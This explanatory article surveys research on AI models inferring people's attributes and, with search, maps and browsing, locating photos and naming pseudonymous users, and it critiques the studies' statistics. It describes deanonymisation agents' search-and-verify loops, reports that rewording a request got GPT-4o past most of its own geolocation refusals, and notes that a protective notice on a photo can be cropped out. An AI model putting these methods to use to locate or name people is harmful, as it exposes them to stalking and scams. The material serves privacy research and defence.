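# How search, maps and browsing turn an AI model's guesses about people into names, addresses and targeted messages

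## From a rough guess to a particular person or place

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text how people's word choice, habits and complaints relate to who they are. A model can often estimate a writer's age, job or home city from a few forum posts, and a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, can often work out roughly where someone took a photo. A *latent inference* is a conclusion that a model can draw from its input and training alone. These inferences are usually rough, and a model can make them whether or not anyone asks.

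Rough guesses about people do limited damage, because a stalker needs an address and a convincing scam email needs a recipient. *Targeting* means reaching a specific real person or place: a name, an address, a contact detail, or a message written for one reader. Models now often work with *tools*, which are outside services they can call, such as a search engine, a map or a web browser. How much of the targeting a model can do without these tools is an empirical question.

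### What a model infers on its own

Most research on latent inference in language models goes back to *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab, Vero and colleagues. Until then, privacy researchers had mostly worried about memorisation, where a model repeats personal data from its training set. Inference can also expose people whose data was never used in training, because it works on any text that someone pastes in. In one example, a commenter complains about a nasty intersection and the wait for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, infers that the writer is in Melbourne, where drivers use this unusual manoeuvre.

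For the main test, the researchers took 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, labelled eight attributes by hand, and had nine models make three ranked guesses at each. They counted a guess as right if it matched the human label, and did not ask the users themselves. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex, and was 86.2% for location. GPT-4 cost about a hundredth as much as the human labellers. After a commercial anonymiser removed the place names it could detect, GPT-4 still guessed about 55% of locations correctly.

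Unlike the models, the labellers could see which topic forum a comment came from and, for the hardest labels, could use a search engine. Yet GPT-4 did better on the labels for which humans typically used a search engine than on those one difficulty level lower, which required more reasoning. For stable, well-documented facts, such as where people drink a certain local drink, a large model has already learned much of what a search engine would find, so a search tool should add little.

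In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) later drew similar inferences from photos in which the clues do not come from any person in the frame, and more capable models were more accurate. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) moved from single pictures to collections. Staab and colleagues never released the Reddit profiles they used, as *SPARC* (2026) notes, so text researchers often use a synthetic substitute called SynthPAI, which contains more than 7,800 comments written by AI agents playing invented people.

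Models also draw such conclusions without being asked. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that a user's name or job shifted the internal activations of four open models towards a particular gender, race or class. The paper also tested GPT-5, which declined over 98% of the time and requested more context when asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". But when its stored notes contained only the user's favourite sports, GPT-5 recommended the stereotypically male job in 82.7% of cases if people associate those sports with men, and in 62.5% if people associate them with women.

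Readings of internal activations deserve some suspicion. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined an earlier result in which simple classifiers predicted users' age, gender, education and social class from Llama-2-Chat-13B's activations with 94–98% accuracy. Counts of words and letter sequences in the conversations predicted these traits almost as well, so the high accuracy does not show that the model builds a picture of its user. The GPT-5 result does not depend on such readings.

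*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o did no better when it went over the posts in several passes than when it answered a single direct prompt. On SynthPAI, the direct prompt got 88.7% of attributes right, and a multi-step workflow that brought in no outside facts got 88.3%. On real Reddit histories, the direct prompt got 94.8% and the workflow 82.2%, counting only age and sex, and only users whom every method could process. This is one workflow on one ageing model, so it settles little about agents in general, but it suggests that any gain from using an agent comes mostly from the information it can fetch.

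### How an agent narrows the field

An *agent* is a model run in a loop, choosing a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on search histories that the internet company AOL released without names in 2006. They first removed histories in which users plainly identified themselves.

The agent begins with a hypothesis. In one case, it inferred a rough profile of a likely job, area and way of life from repeated searches about a specialised profession, some local institutions and certain venues. This step is latent inference and needs no tool. The agent then turns part of the profile into a search query, collects people who might fit from the results, and tests them against clues it has not used yet. It rules out someone with the right job in the wrong town, for example, and looks for further evidence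 about anyone who still fits. It repeats these steps with a more specific hypothesis until one candidate fits well enough to name, or until it runs out of leads and *abstains*, meaning that it declines to give an answer.

Ko and colleagues chose 40 histories in which the same places, jobs or interests recurred, and from these the agent produced 10 identities that the researchers could corroborate. Nobody knows how many of the 40 could have been identified, so this result does not give a success rate. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), a similar web-searching agent abstained on about a quarter of the profiles in a test on the technology forum Hacker News.

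In this loop, a search engine supplies candidates and current facts, such as a change of employer since the model's training ended. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who posts about a first accepted conference paper. A model can infer that the person is an author at the conference, but not which one until it opens the conference's public list. The model can also check a guess against a web page or a map. This may be more useful than another clue, because a plausible wrong answer looks just like a right one until outside evidence contradicts it.

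A model can't infer contact details such as a phone number from someone's writing unless it has memorised them. Chen and colleagues' own agent starts with a name and an affiliation, which is where the AOL agent stops, and fills in the rest. It compiled profiles with over 90% factual accuracy within ten minutes, for under three dollars each.

In a working agent, it is hard to separate what the model did from what the search engine did. Lermen and colleagues concede that their agent has this problem because it depends on opaque search systems. The cleanest way to separate the two is a *tool ablation*, an experiment that runs the same model on the same task with and without a tool.

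### The arithmetic of narrowing

In information theory, bits measure how much a clue narrows down the possible people or places. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking one person out of about 8 billion takes log₂(8,000,000,000) ≈ 33 bits.

Suppose the hook-turn commenter's other posts point to a woman between 45 and 50. Melbourne has roughly 5 million people, of whom perhaps 180,000 fit that description. Narrowing 8 billion people to 180,000 takes about 15.5 bits, nearly half of the roughly 33 bits needed to identify one person. A model can get this far without any tool, by guessing the writer's city, sex and age. Singling her out from the remaining 180,000 women would take about 17.5 more bits.

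Places work the same way, with area in place of population. Shrinking a circle's radius from 25 km to 500 m divides its area by 50² = 2,500, which takes log₂(2,500) ≈ 11 bits of information. In a city with 5,000 residents per square kilometre, the smaller circle still holds about 4,000 people, so identifying one of them takes about another 12 bits.

Bits from different clues add up only when the clues are independent. "Works in a hospital," for example, adds little to "nurse." A wrong clue is worse than a redundant one, because if the city is wrong, every later clue narrows the search among the wrong people. The number of bits also doesn't measure harm. Narrowing 8 billion people to 2 million takes 12 bits, the same as narrowing 4,000 to one, but only the second singles out a person who could be harmed.

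### Re-identification before language models

*Re-identification*, linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to a real person, is much older than language models. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney (2000) estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of the US population (216 million of 248 million people) were likely to be unique by five-digit postal code, gender and full date of birth. The share fell to 53% when she used town instead of postal code, and to 18% when she used county.

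The 87% figure is roughly consistent with a calculation in bits of information. *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, on John D. Cook's blog, calculates that the three facts together provide 29.7 bits, and singling out one US resident takes between 28 and 29. The small surplus does not make everyone unique, because people are concentrated in some postal codes and age groups. The 87% figure is also less certain than its fame suggests. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle repeated the analysis with 2000 census data and got 63%, which is still a majority of the population.

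A person can be unique in a table and still be unnamed. To attach names to such records, Sweeney paid 20 dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the names, addresses, postal codes, birth dates and genders of 54,805 people. Anyone could match the list to hospital records that included postal codes, birth dates and genders but no names. The list supplied candidates and, through their addresses, a way to contact them, as a search tool does for an AI agent today.

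The best-known attack of the period needed no demographic facts. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much an attacker would have to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their algorithm scores every record by how well it matches the ratings and dates that the attacker knows. Rarely rated films count for more because they narrow the search far more than blockbusters do. The algorithm reports a match only if the best score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores.

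Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the 480,000 subscribers' records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days singled out 68%. For the other 32%, those two ratings cut the information still needed to identify a record from about 19 bits to about 3.

To link the records to real people, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared them with public ratings by a few dozen users of the film site IMDb, whose terms kept the sample small. They found two matches, one scoring 28 standard deviations above the next-best candidate and the other 15. Both matches were very strong, but nobody could confirm them. The 99% figure applies to subscribers whose tastes an attacker already knows, and is easily mistaken for the share of subscribers whom someone actually named.

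### Scoring an attacker who may decline to answer

A single accuracy figure is not enough, because a system can decline to answer. *Precision* is the share of its answers that are correct. *Recall* is the share of all findable people or places that it correctly identifies.

A later project by Sweeney's team makes a compact example. As *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), on the blog Schneier on Security, recounts, 579 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which publishes people's genetic and health data, had given their postal code, birth date and gender. The team named 241 of them and gave no name for the other 338. About 97% of the names were right, or roughly 234 people. Precision was therefore 97%, and recall, counting all 579 as findable, was 234 ÷ 579, about 40%. (The 97% accepts nicknames as matches. *How unique am I?*, on the team's site AboutMyInfo, gives a range of 84–97%.)

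If the team had guessed a name for everyone, it might have found a few more volunteers, but it would surely have attached medical records to many of the wrong people. Abstaining raises precision but lowers recall. High precision at low recall can still be dangerous, since an attacker with thousands of profiles to try can tolerate missing most of them.

### Practical obscurity

All this was possible by 2008, but most pseudonymous people stayed unidentified, largely because finding them was too much work. *Practical obscurity* is the protection people have when facts about them are public but take too much effort to find and combine.

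The idea comes from a legal case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for one man's "rap sheet", a summary of his arrests and convictions, under the law that lets anyone request US government records. Much of the information in a rap sheet is already public in some courthouse, but the Supreme Court ruled against the journalists. Its opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, contrasts records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses and police stations across the country with "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The phrase "practical obscurity" came from the government's side of the argument. Schulz's encyclopedia entry, *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, credits the decision with bringing the concept into freedom-of-information law. A Department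 of Justice summary quotes the Court as holding that the privacy interest in keeping rap sheets obscure "will always be high". The ruling limits what an agency must release but does not stop a private person from compiling the same facts.

An agent with a search tool can more or less produce that computerised summary on demand. Ko and colleagues argue that anonymisation held up in the past because linking records was expensive. Lermen and colleagues, whose agent costs one to four dollars per profile, conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. That is probably too strong as a general claim, though it is hard to dispute that this protection is weakening. Their Hacker News test used people who had openly linked their accounts to their real names. The researchers removed those links before the test, but they still expect such people to be easier to find than most.

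This makes it hard to decide whether a risk assessment of a new model should examine the model alone, the model with its tools, or the whole deployment. By itself, the model may narrow the possibilities only to a woman in her late forties in Melbourne. The remaining 17.5 bits needed to identify her may come from records that were already public, found through a search engine that another company runs. The maker of the product decides which tools to switch on and which requests to refuse.

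## Locating a photograph with and without search and maps

The effect of tools is easiest to measure when a model guesses where a photograph was taken, because the right answer is a point on a map. Researchers can measure the error of each guess in metres and see whether it shrinks or grows when the model has a search engine.

How much a model needs search and maps to locate a photo depends on the photo. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models without tools on four collections of photos. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, came within 1 km for 61% of the photos in a set that imitates social media posts, most of which contain some text. It came within 1 km for 19–23% of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. For street views sampled from around the world, it came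 within 100 km only 11.6% of the time.

Landmarks inflate the scores too. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated photos that deliberately show a world-famous landmark from the rest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, again without tools, named the right city for 73% of the landmark photos and 48% of the others. Someone hiding from a stalker presumably doesn't pose in front of famous landmarks, so a useful privacy test needs pictures of ordinary homes and streets.

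### Ordinary homes, no tools

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) built such a test, DoxBench, in *Doxing via the Lens*. ("Doxing" means exposing someone's private details.) They took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California, some from a moving car and some on foot, and staged more than 100 scenes with themselves as the subjects. The phones recorded the true coordinates.

The test sorts photos into three privacy levels. Level 1 photos show an identifiable person away from any home. Level 2 photos show a home or the area right next to it, with nobody identifiable. Level 3 photos show an identifiable person at a home. Luo and colleagues rank a home above a person in the street because a home address stays useful to a stalker for years, while a café visit ends soon. In another 46 photos, the clues to the location are mainly in reflections. These photos were based on a Japanese case in which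 a stalker worked out where a pop singer lived from a reflection in her eyes.

A guess counts as precise if it falls within 1,850 feet (564 m) of the true spot. Luo and colleagues took this distance from California's consumer privacy law, which treats device data that can locate someone within that radius as sensitive personal information. The law covers data from devices, so a lucky guess from a photo does not obviously break it, and the threshold is best treated as a measure of precision. A circle of that size covers about one square kilometre, so in a city a precise guess can still leave thousands of people to choose from.

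On a crowdworking site, 268 people with less than six months' experience of locating photos tried the same task. They could search the internet, and they got within the threshold for 6.0% of the photos. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 19.7%, OpenAI's GPT-5 for 17.4% and OpenAI's o3 for 14.7%. At least o3 had no tools in this test.

The more private photos were harder to locate. For models that reason step by step before answering, the average share of precise guesses fell by 11 percentage points from Level 1 to Level 2, and by almost 3 more at Level 3. Only 3.5% of guesses from reflections were precise.

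Some scores were low partly because the models declined to answer. GPT-4o gave a usable address for only 13% of the photos, but nearly half of those addresses were within the threshold. When Luo and colleagues reworded the request, GPT-4o answered for about three quarters of the photos it had previously declined, and its answers were within the threshold for 11.6% of all the declined photos. A low score in this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

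### Adding search to o3

To see whether the results held outside California, Luo and colleagues collected 50 further images from Google Street View, covering large and small US cities. All were Level 3, with the faces blurred. They ran o3 on these images twice, with and without an internet search tool, which is the closest the paper comes to isolating the effect of a tool.

With search, o3 placed 34% of the images within the threshold, compared with 16% without it. The median error fell from 6.42 km to 1.09 km, and the mean from 8.09 km to 3.06 km. By the paper's information measure, the tools added about 4 bits, narrowing the possible area roughly sixteenfold. Both versions gave an answer for every image, so skipped images do not explain the difference.

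But 34% of 50 images is 17, and 16% is 8. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 22–48% with tools and 8–29% without. If the two runs had used different images, the margin of error on the 18-point gain would be about 17 points either way, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 35 points.

The two runs used the same images, which makes the comparison stronger, but how much stronger depends on how many images went from wrong to right with search and how many went from right to wrong. If o3 gained nine images with search and lost none, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about once in 250 tries. If it instead gained 17 and lost all 8 that it had placed correctly without search, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about once in nine tries. The totals fit both cases. The first is much more plausible, and search probably did help o3 here, but the size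 of the gain is very uncertain.

These images may also favor a model that can search. They came from Google's street imagery, so each has a near-identical image online, which a phone photo of someone's porch usually doesn't. A better model also recovers part of the gain without search. GPT-5, with no tools, placed 23% of the images it answered within the threshold.

Luo and colleagues also ran a second test, with results that look more dramatic. They retried photos for which o3 had missed by more than 30 km or given no usable address, about 33 judging by the percentages, in the web version of o3, which can search and zoom. The median error fell from 64 km to 27 km, the mean error fell from 169 km to 43 km, and the number of photos placed in the right neighbourhood rose from one to nine.

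This test overstates how much the tools help because it included only photos that o3 had failed to locate without them. Suppose o3, without tools, locates a certain photo correctly on half of its attempts. That photo has a 50% chance of being included in the test, and if it is, a second attempt without tools would succeed half the time. The test attributes all such successes to the tools. It also can't show whether search would have led o3 to the wrong answer on photos it had already located correctly, because those photos were excluded.

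The switch from the API, which programs use to send requests to a model, to the web interface is a separate problem because the web product can zoom into an image as well as search. It may also have different hidden instructions and let the model think for a different length of time than the API runs, which used a medium setting. Any of these differences could account for part of the improvement. A fair test would draw photos at random and run them through one interface, with search off and then on.

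In the retest, the share of answers in the right metropolitan area rose only from 56% to 61%, while the number in the right neighbourhood rose from one to nine. The tools seem to have narrowed guesses that were already in the right area more than they corrected guesses in the wrong one.

### Checking guesses against a map

A much larger experiment shows the same pattern and a possible downside. In *Thinking with Map*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave map tools to Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Several of the researchers work at AMAP, Alibaba's map service.

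Their agent guesses and checks much like the one Ko and colleagues ran on search histories, but it checks against a map. It proposes one or more places from the photo, looks up clues such as a shop's name or a junction's layout, and keeps the candidates that match. Without the map, it would have to rely on what the model learned in training, which for most models doesn't include the location of an ordinary noodle shop.

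The test set, MAPBench, has 2,500 recent photos of shopfronts and streets in 20 Chinese cities, 599 classed as "easy" and 1,901 as "hard". The table gives the share of photos the model placed within each distance of the true location, according to Ji and colleagues.

| Distance | Easy: no tools | Easy: maps | Easy: maps and training | Hard: no tools | Hard: maps | Hard: maps and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
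| 500 m | 4.0% | 33.1% | 41.5% | 0.2% | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| 2 km | 21.9% | 40.3% | 50.9% | 1.9% | 12.1% | 14.7% |
| 25 km | 72.0% | 56.9% | 79.4% | 14.2% | 19.1% | 31.6% |
| 750 km | 83.3% | 64.7% | 89.7% | 52.8% | 38.3% | 67.2% |

On the easy photos, maps made the model eight times as likely to guess within 500 m of where a photo was taken, but noticeably less likely to guess within 25 km. With 599 photos, chance does not explain either change.

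The two changes probably have the same cause. A map lookup returns an exact point, so the answer tends to be either almost perfect or badly wrong. Of the answers within 25 km, about 6% were also within 500 m without tools, compared with 58% with maps. But a search for a common shop name can also return a branch in another city, and a model that relies on that result replaces a decent guess with a precise but wrong one. Ji and colleagues also attribute the loss to wrong search results.

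They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A guess within 500 m earned the full reward and a guess more than 750 km off earned nothing, with several levels in between. After training, accuracy at 25 km on the easy photos rose to 79.4%, which more than made up for the earlier drop. Running the trained agent four times and having a second model choose among the answers brought accuracy at 500 m to 45.0% on the easy photos and 14.9% on the hard ones.

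The trained columns do not isolate the effect of maps, because they compare a trained model that has maps with an untrained one that doesn't. Most of the training photos came from the same collection as the test photos, so some of the recovery may come from practice on Chinese shopfronts rather than better use of the map.

#### How the easy and hard photos were chosen

Ji and colleagues sorted the photos by difficulty using GPT-5, o3 and a larger model from the same family as their own, all without map tools. They counted a photo as easy if at least two of the three models guessed within 10 km of the true location, and as hard otherwise.

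Under this sorting, GPT-5 could score on a hard photo only if both of the other models had missed it by more than 10 km. The sorting therefore partly explains why GPT-5 located only one of the 1,901 hard photos to within 500 m (0.05%), and why o3 had an identical score. Neither score is much use for comparing the two models with an agent that was not used in the sorting.

The easy set has the opposite bias. It consists of photos that models can already place in roughly the right city, and a smaller model from the same family as one of the sorting models probably knows many of the same places. On such photos, tools can do little to improve accuracy at 25 km but could reduce it considerably. The combined results for all 2,500 photos are the fairest summary of the effect of giving a model maps without training it to use them. The loss on the easy photos and the gain on the hard ones cancel out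 at 25 km, where accuracy was 28.0% without maps and 28.1% with them. Accuracy at 500 m rose from 1.1% to 16.2%.

#### Where the photos came from

The agent can query two map services, AMAP and Google's, and AMAP also supplied the test images. Ji and colleagues picked 5,000 places at random from AMAP's listings, took one AMAP photo of each, and used half for training and half for testing. Every test photo therefore shows a place listed in a database the agent can search. A back garden has no such listing, so the gain on MAPBench is close to a best case for the tool.

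On a test set drawn from Google Maps listings, maps raised accuracy at 500 m from 1.1% to 17.8%, but the same objection applies because the agent can query Google's maps too. GeoBench is a better check because it mixes photos from the web with street panoramas and satellite images from other providers. On GeoBench, maps raised accuracy at 500 m from 12.2% to 49.8%, though accuracy at 25 km slipped from 71.5% to 68.3%. The gain therefore does not depend on the test photos coming from AMAP. But Wu and colleagues classed 37.5% of the GeoBench images they examined as deliberate pictures of world-famous landmarks, which are the easiest places to find on a map and the least private. It is still unclear how much maps help with a photo of an ordinary house.

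### When tools add little or do harm

Ji and colleagues also gave their untrained model one type of tool at a time, and maps improved its precision far more than the others. Over all 2,500 photos, the model placed 1.1% within 500 m of the true location with no tools, 1.5% with image zoom, 1.8% with web search and 16.2% with maps. All three tools reduced the share of answers within 750 km, which is about the right country or region. Maps reduced it the most, from 60% to 45%.

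Web search barely helped this model, whereas it seems to have helped o3 a lot. This may be because o3 is a stronger model and searches better, or because the American streets in the o3 test are better documented on the web than Chinese shopfronts. Nobody has tested the two explanations by running both models on the same photos with the same search tool.

Results for GeoVista, a small open model trained to search the web and zoom into pictures, also suggest that search does not make up for a model's limited knowledge. In Ji and colleagues' tests, it placed 0.3% of the easy photos within 500 m and none of the hard ones. That test is a little unfair because GeoVista's training did not focus on giving coordinates, but the model also trails when asked only which city a photo shows. On the photos that Wu and colleagues kept after removing landmarks, it named the right city 35% of the time, against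 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with no tools.

#### Looking around and searching by image

In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used Google Street View pictures from around the world to test two very different tools on models that are now old.

One tool let a model turn the camera and request more views before guessing again, up to a total of five guesses. GPT-4o's mean error fell by 28%, from 861 km to 619 km. The paper's headline figure is a 30.6% cut for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the distances in its results table, 1,378 km and 995 km, give a cut of 27.8%. The smaller GPT-4o mini improved by 14% and did not improve further after its second guess.

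This tool gives the model more information than a real attacker would have. The software has to know where the camera stands to fetch another view, so each request shows the model more of the true location. Someone with a stranger's photo can't turn the camera to read the street sign behind it. The experiment measures how well models use extra evidence, but it does not show that tools can find the place.

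The other tool was reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures on the web. It does resemble what an attacker might try, but it made GPT-4o less accurate. The median error rose from 197 km to 368 km, and the mean from 793 km to 1,470 km. Jay and colleagues suspect that irrelevant results misled the model.

They also report that the share of guesses in the right country fell from 80% to under 4%. That is hard to believe, because half of the guesses were still within 368 km of the target. A scoring fault seems more likely. For example, the model may have left the country out of its second answer. The distances do not depend on country names, so the finding that the tool made the guesses worse probably stands.

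#### Fewer "unknown" answers

In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that estimates how hard a photo is to locate, then decides what to try. It can search by image, crop the photo to isolate telling details, or reuse approaches that worked for similar photos. They compared it with plain o3 on 1,000 Flickr photos.

The gains were small and uneven. The share of photos placed in the right city rose from 58.0% to 63.2% for those the agent rated easy, fell from 30.2% to 28.8% for moderate ones, and rose from 9.7% to 11.7% for difficult ones. The last gain amounts to about seven more photos out of 349. Reverse image search by itself was riskier, cutting the share of moderate photos placed in the right country from 60.1% to 50.9%.

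The largest change was that the system declined to answer less often. On difficult photos, "unknown" answers fell from 45.8% to 22.6%. The agent answered about 81 more of these photos than o3 did, but most of the new answers were wrong. The number with the right country rose by about 16, and the number with the right city by about 7. Zhang and colleagues present the drop in "unknown" answers as a sign of greater risk, which is true in one sense.

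On difficult photos, the agent had higher recall than plain o3 but lower precision. When it named a country, it was right about 52% of the time, compared with about 66% for plain o3, assuming that "unknown" means no location at all. An attacker who can check each answer would prefer the agent. For everyone else, a confident wrong answer may be worse than no answer, especially for whoever lives at the wrong place. On easy photos, the agent answered more often and was also right more often when it did.

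Zhang and colleagues also ran their agent on the DoxBench photos, which are closer to the pictures people would want to protect. The tools did not help there. By their scoring, plain o3 named the right city for about 113 of the 500 photos and the agent for about 103. GPT-4o dropped from about 147 to 116. They attribute this to the photos' many, sometimes conflicting clues, because an agent that follows every clue gives too much weight to the misleading ones. For example, British-style decorations on an American house can lead it to guess a location in Europe.

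### Newer models

The models in these comparisons date mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models have improved a good deal since. A more recent test, *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), had 23 models play a version of GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street view is. The models could turn the camera, zoom and move along the street, but in the main test they had no map, search engine or other access to the web.

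On 42 rounds from the game's world championships, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best among the models, averaging 4,352 points out of 5,000, which corresponds to a miss of about 207 km. The better of the two human finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, or about 70 km. The humans had only one minute but could click on a map, while the models had up to 40 steps but had to state coordinates from memory. Misses on DoxBench were only a few kilometres, but these rounds could be anywhere in the world that Street View covers, including empty country roads.

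The top four models hardly used the ability to move, averaging about three moves or fewer per location. When Mao and colleagues cropped each view to its top or bottom half, Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33%. The strongest models seem to rely mainly on latent inference. In early 2025, by contrast, extra views still reduced the large models' error by more than a quarter.

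Abstention makes the ranking harder to interpret, as it did for GPT-4o on DoxBench. Across all the models, about 39% of attempts on one set of 80 locations scored zero, mostly because the model gave no answer, even though any guess would have earned something. GPT-5.2's overall average of 1,243 points on that set badly understates its ability, because it averaged 4,324 on the locations it did answer. That is slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored while answering all of them, although GPT-5.2 may have picked the easier ones.

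Better models still seem to need maps to locate a photo at street level. On Ji and colleagues' easy photos, o3 and the newer GPT-5 both came within 25 km about nine times out of ten, but o3 came within 500 m on only 7.7% of photos and GPT-5 on 9.0%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had Google's search and maps, reached 20.9%. Because these are different models, the comparison only suggests that the tools helped. A model could plausibly learn what a city looks like from its training data without learning the coordinates of every shop.

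### Protecting the photo itself

Removing the location data that a phone stores in a photo file is a sensible step before posting, but it does nothing against these methods because the models work from the picture itself. Zhang and colleagues altered this data and found almost no effect on either o3 or their agent.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with a visible notice on the image stating that geolocation is prohibited. Plain o3 answered "unknown" 94% of the time, up from 33%, and their o3 agent did so 84% of the time, up from 21%. But the notice works only if the model follows it. With GPT-4o inside the same agent, "unknown" answers rose only from 10% to 17%. They think the notice has less effect as the agent works through several steps. An attacker could also crop the notice out.

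Hiding clues works better when there is only one good clue. Luo and colleagues gave o3, with its tools, a photo of a church that it could identify from an unusual steel cross. When they covered the cross, o3 could identify only the city. In another photo, covering the main clue made no difference because the waterfront and railway tracks were enough. They also blurred clues by hand in about 20 photos, which reduced the share that Gemini 2.5 Pro placed within the 1,850-foot threshold from half to a quarter. The models apparently had no tools in that test.

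The most effective defence tested is Wu and colleagues' own system, GeoCloak, which uses AI to edit the photo. It finds small details that reveal the location, such as a sign in a local script, and erases them or substitutes plausible ones from somewhere else. If that is not enough, it adds subtle noise designed to disrupt the models' predictions. Averaged over 11 combinations of model and method, GeoCloak cut the share of correctly named cities from 41% to 10%. Two older defences that use only noise left it at 20% and 25%, and human raters scored their image quality much lower.

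GeoVista was the only one of the 11 attackers that used outside tools. GeoCloak reduced its accuracy from 35% to 11%, a similar proportional drop to that of Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools, which fell from 51% to 14%. So the protection still worked against web search, at least when a small model was searching. A stronger agent with maps might detect that a replaced sign doesn't fit the street around it, or the false sign might lead it confidently to the wrong country. GeoCloak takes about eight minutes and costs about 32 cents per photo, and it can't protect copies that are already online.

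## Naming the people behind pseudonymous accounts and redacted interviews

A wrong name identifies somebody else, whereas a wrong guess about where a photo was taken can still be close. Experiments on naming people therefore count correct names, wrong names and abstentions. They also need authors whose identities the researchers can check, and these are scarce because people who post under a pseudonym rarely reveal their real names.

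Lermen and colleagues got around this by testing people who weren't hiding. They selected 338 Hacker News users whose public biographies linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts into a profile. The researchers then had direct identifiers removed, such as names, account handles, personal websites and the titles of the user's own projects. Employers, universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues stayed in. An agent with web search then tried to name the person from the profile.

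The agent named 226 of the 338 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and it abstained on 86. The paper does not account for the remaining user. Precision was 226 ÷ 251, or 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86–93%. Lermen and colleagues say that a human investigator could take hours to do what their agent did for one to four dollars, which is plausible, but they report no test with investigators.

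Two smaller tests on the discussion site Reddit went less well. Among 25 academics whose usernames revealed their real names, the agent named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly. Among 36 people who had posted their own LinkedIn address in a forum about software careers, it named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly. The career posts were probably too generic, since many people discuss job hunting without mentioning an employer or project.

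The agent had web search in all of these tests, so they don't show how many of the 226 the model would have named from memory. They also don't show how many a person with the same profile and an ordinary search engine would have found.

### What reasoning adds to a search

To study the parts of the process separately, Lermen and colleagues replaced the open web with a fixed database of about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts. They also reversed the task, so that the attacker starts with someone's LinkedIn profile and looks for that person's Hacker News account, as a stalker might. The researchers had 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners all had accounts in the database.

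Their method has four stages:

- **Extract:** a language model condenses each person's posts into a short description of facts that could help to identify them.
- **Search:** software turns each description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together, and shortlists the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
- **Reason:** one model picks the likeliest account from the shortlist, or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
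- **Calibrate:** each match gets a confidence score, and the attacker discards matches below a cutoff.

The table shows what share of the 987 people's accounts each method found. The first row gives results for a version of the Netflix attack adapted to facts such as employers and programming languages.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
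| Search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search plus reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search plus reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning roughly doubled recall at 90% precision and raised it tenfold at 99%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 33.0% instead of 45.1% for what looks like the same setting, without explaining the difference, but the gain is large either way.) An embedding search is good at finding people who resemble the target but bad at telling which of them is the target. Two engineers at the same company in the same city will have similar descriptions, and it takes a closer reading to notice that only one of them has a daughter.

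Some of the tenfold gain comes from a change in the confidence score rather than from better choices. Search alone used the gap between the two most similar accounts as its score, while the full method used the checking model's own confidence rating. Another Reddit test comes closer to separating the two effects. Lermen and colleagues split 5,000 users' histories in two, dropped a year in the middle, and tried to match each earlier half to its later half among 10,000 candidates. At 99% precision, search alone matched 16.0% of users. Letting a model choose from the 15 closest candidates raised this to 20.3%. Most of the gain came from having a model rank the proposed matches against one another to identify which to trust, which raised the share to 38.4%.

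"Search" here means a lookup in a database that the researchers had built. Every language-model method in the table used it, so the experiment is not a tool ablation. It varied how much a model did with the results, and so measures what reasoning adds to search.

The fixed database let the researchers vary the difficulty by changing the number of candidate accounts. With 1,000 candidates, recall at 90% precision was 68.3% for search plus reasoning and 47.6% for search alone. With 89,000, these fell to 55.2% and 26.6%, so reasoning also made the method less sensitive to the number of candidates. Extending the trend to a million accounts gives about 45% for search plus reasoning, though nobody has tested this.

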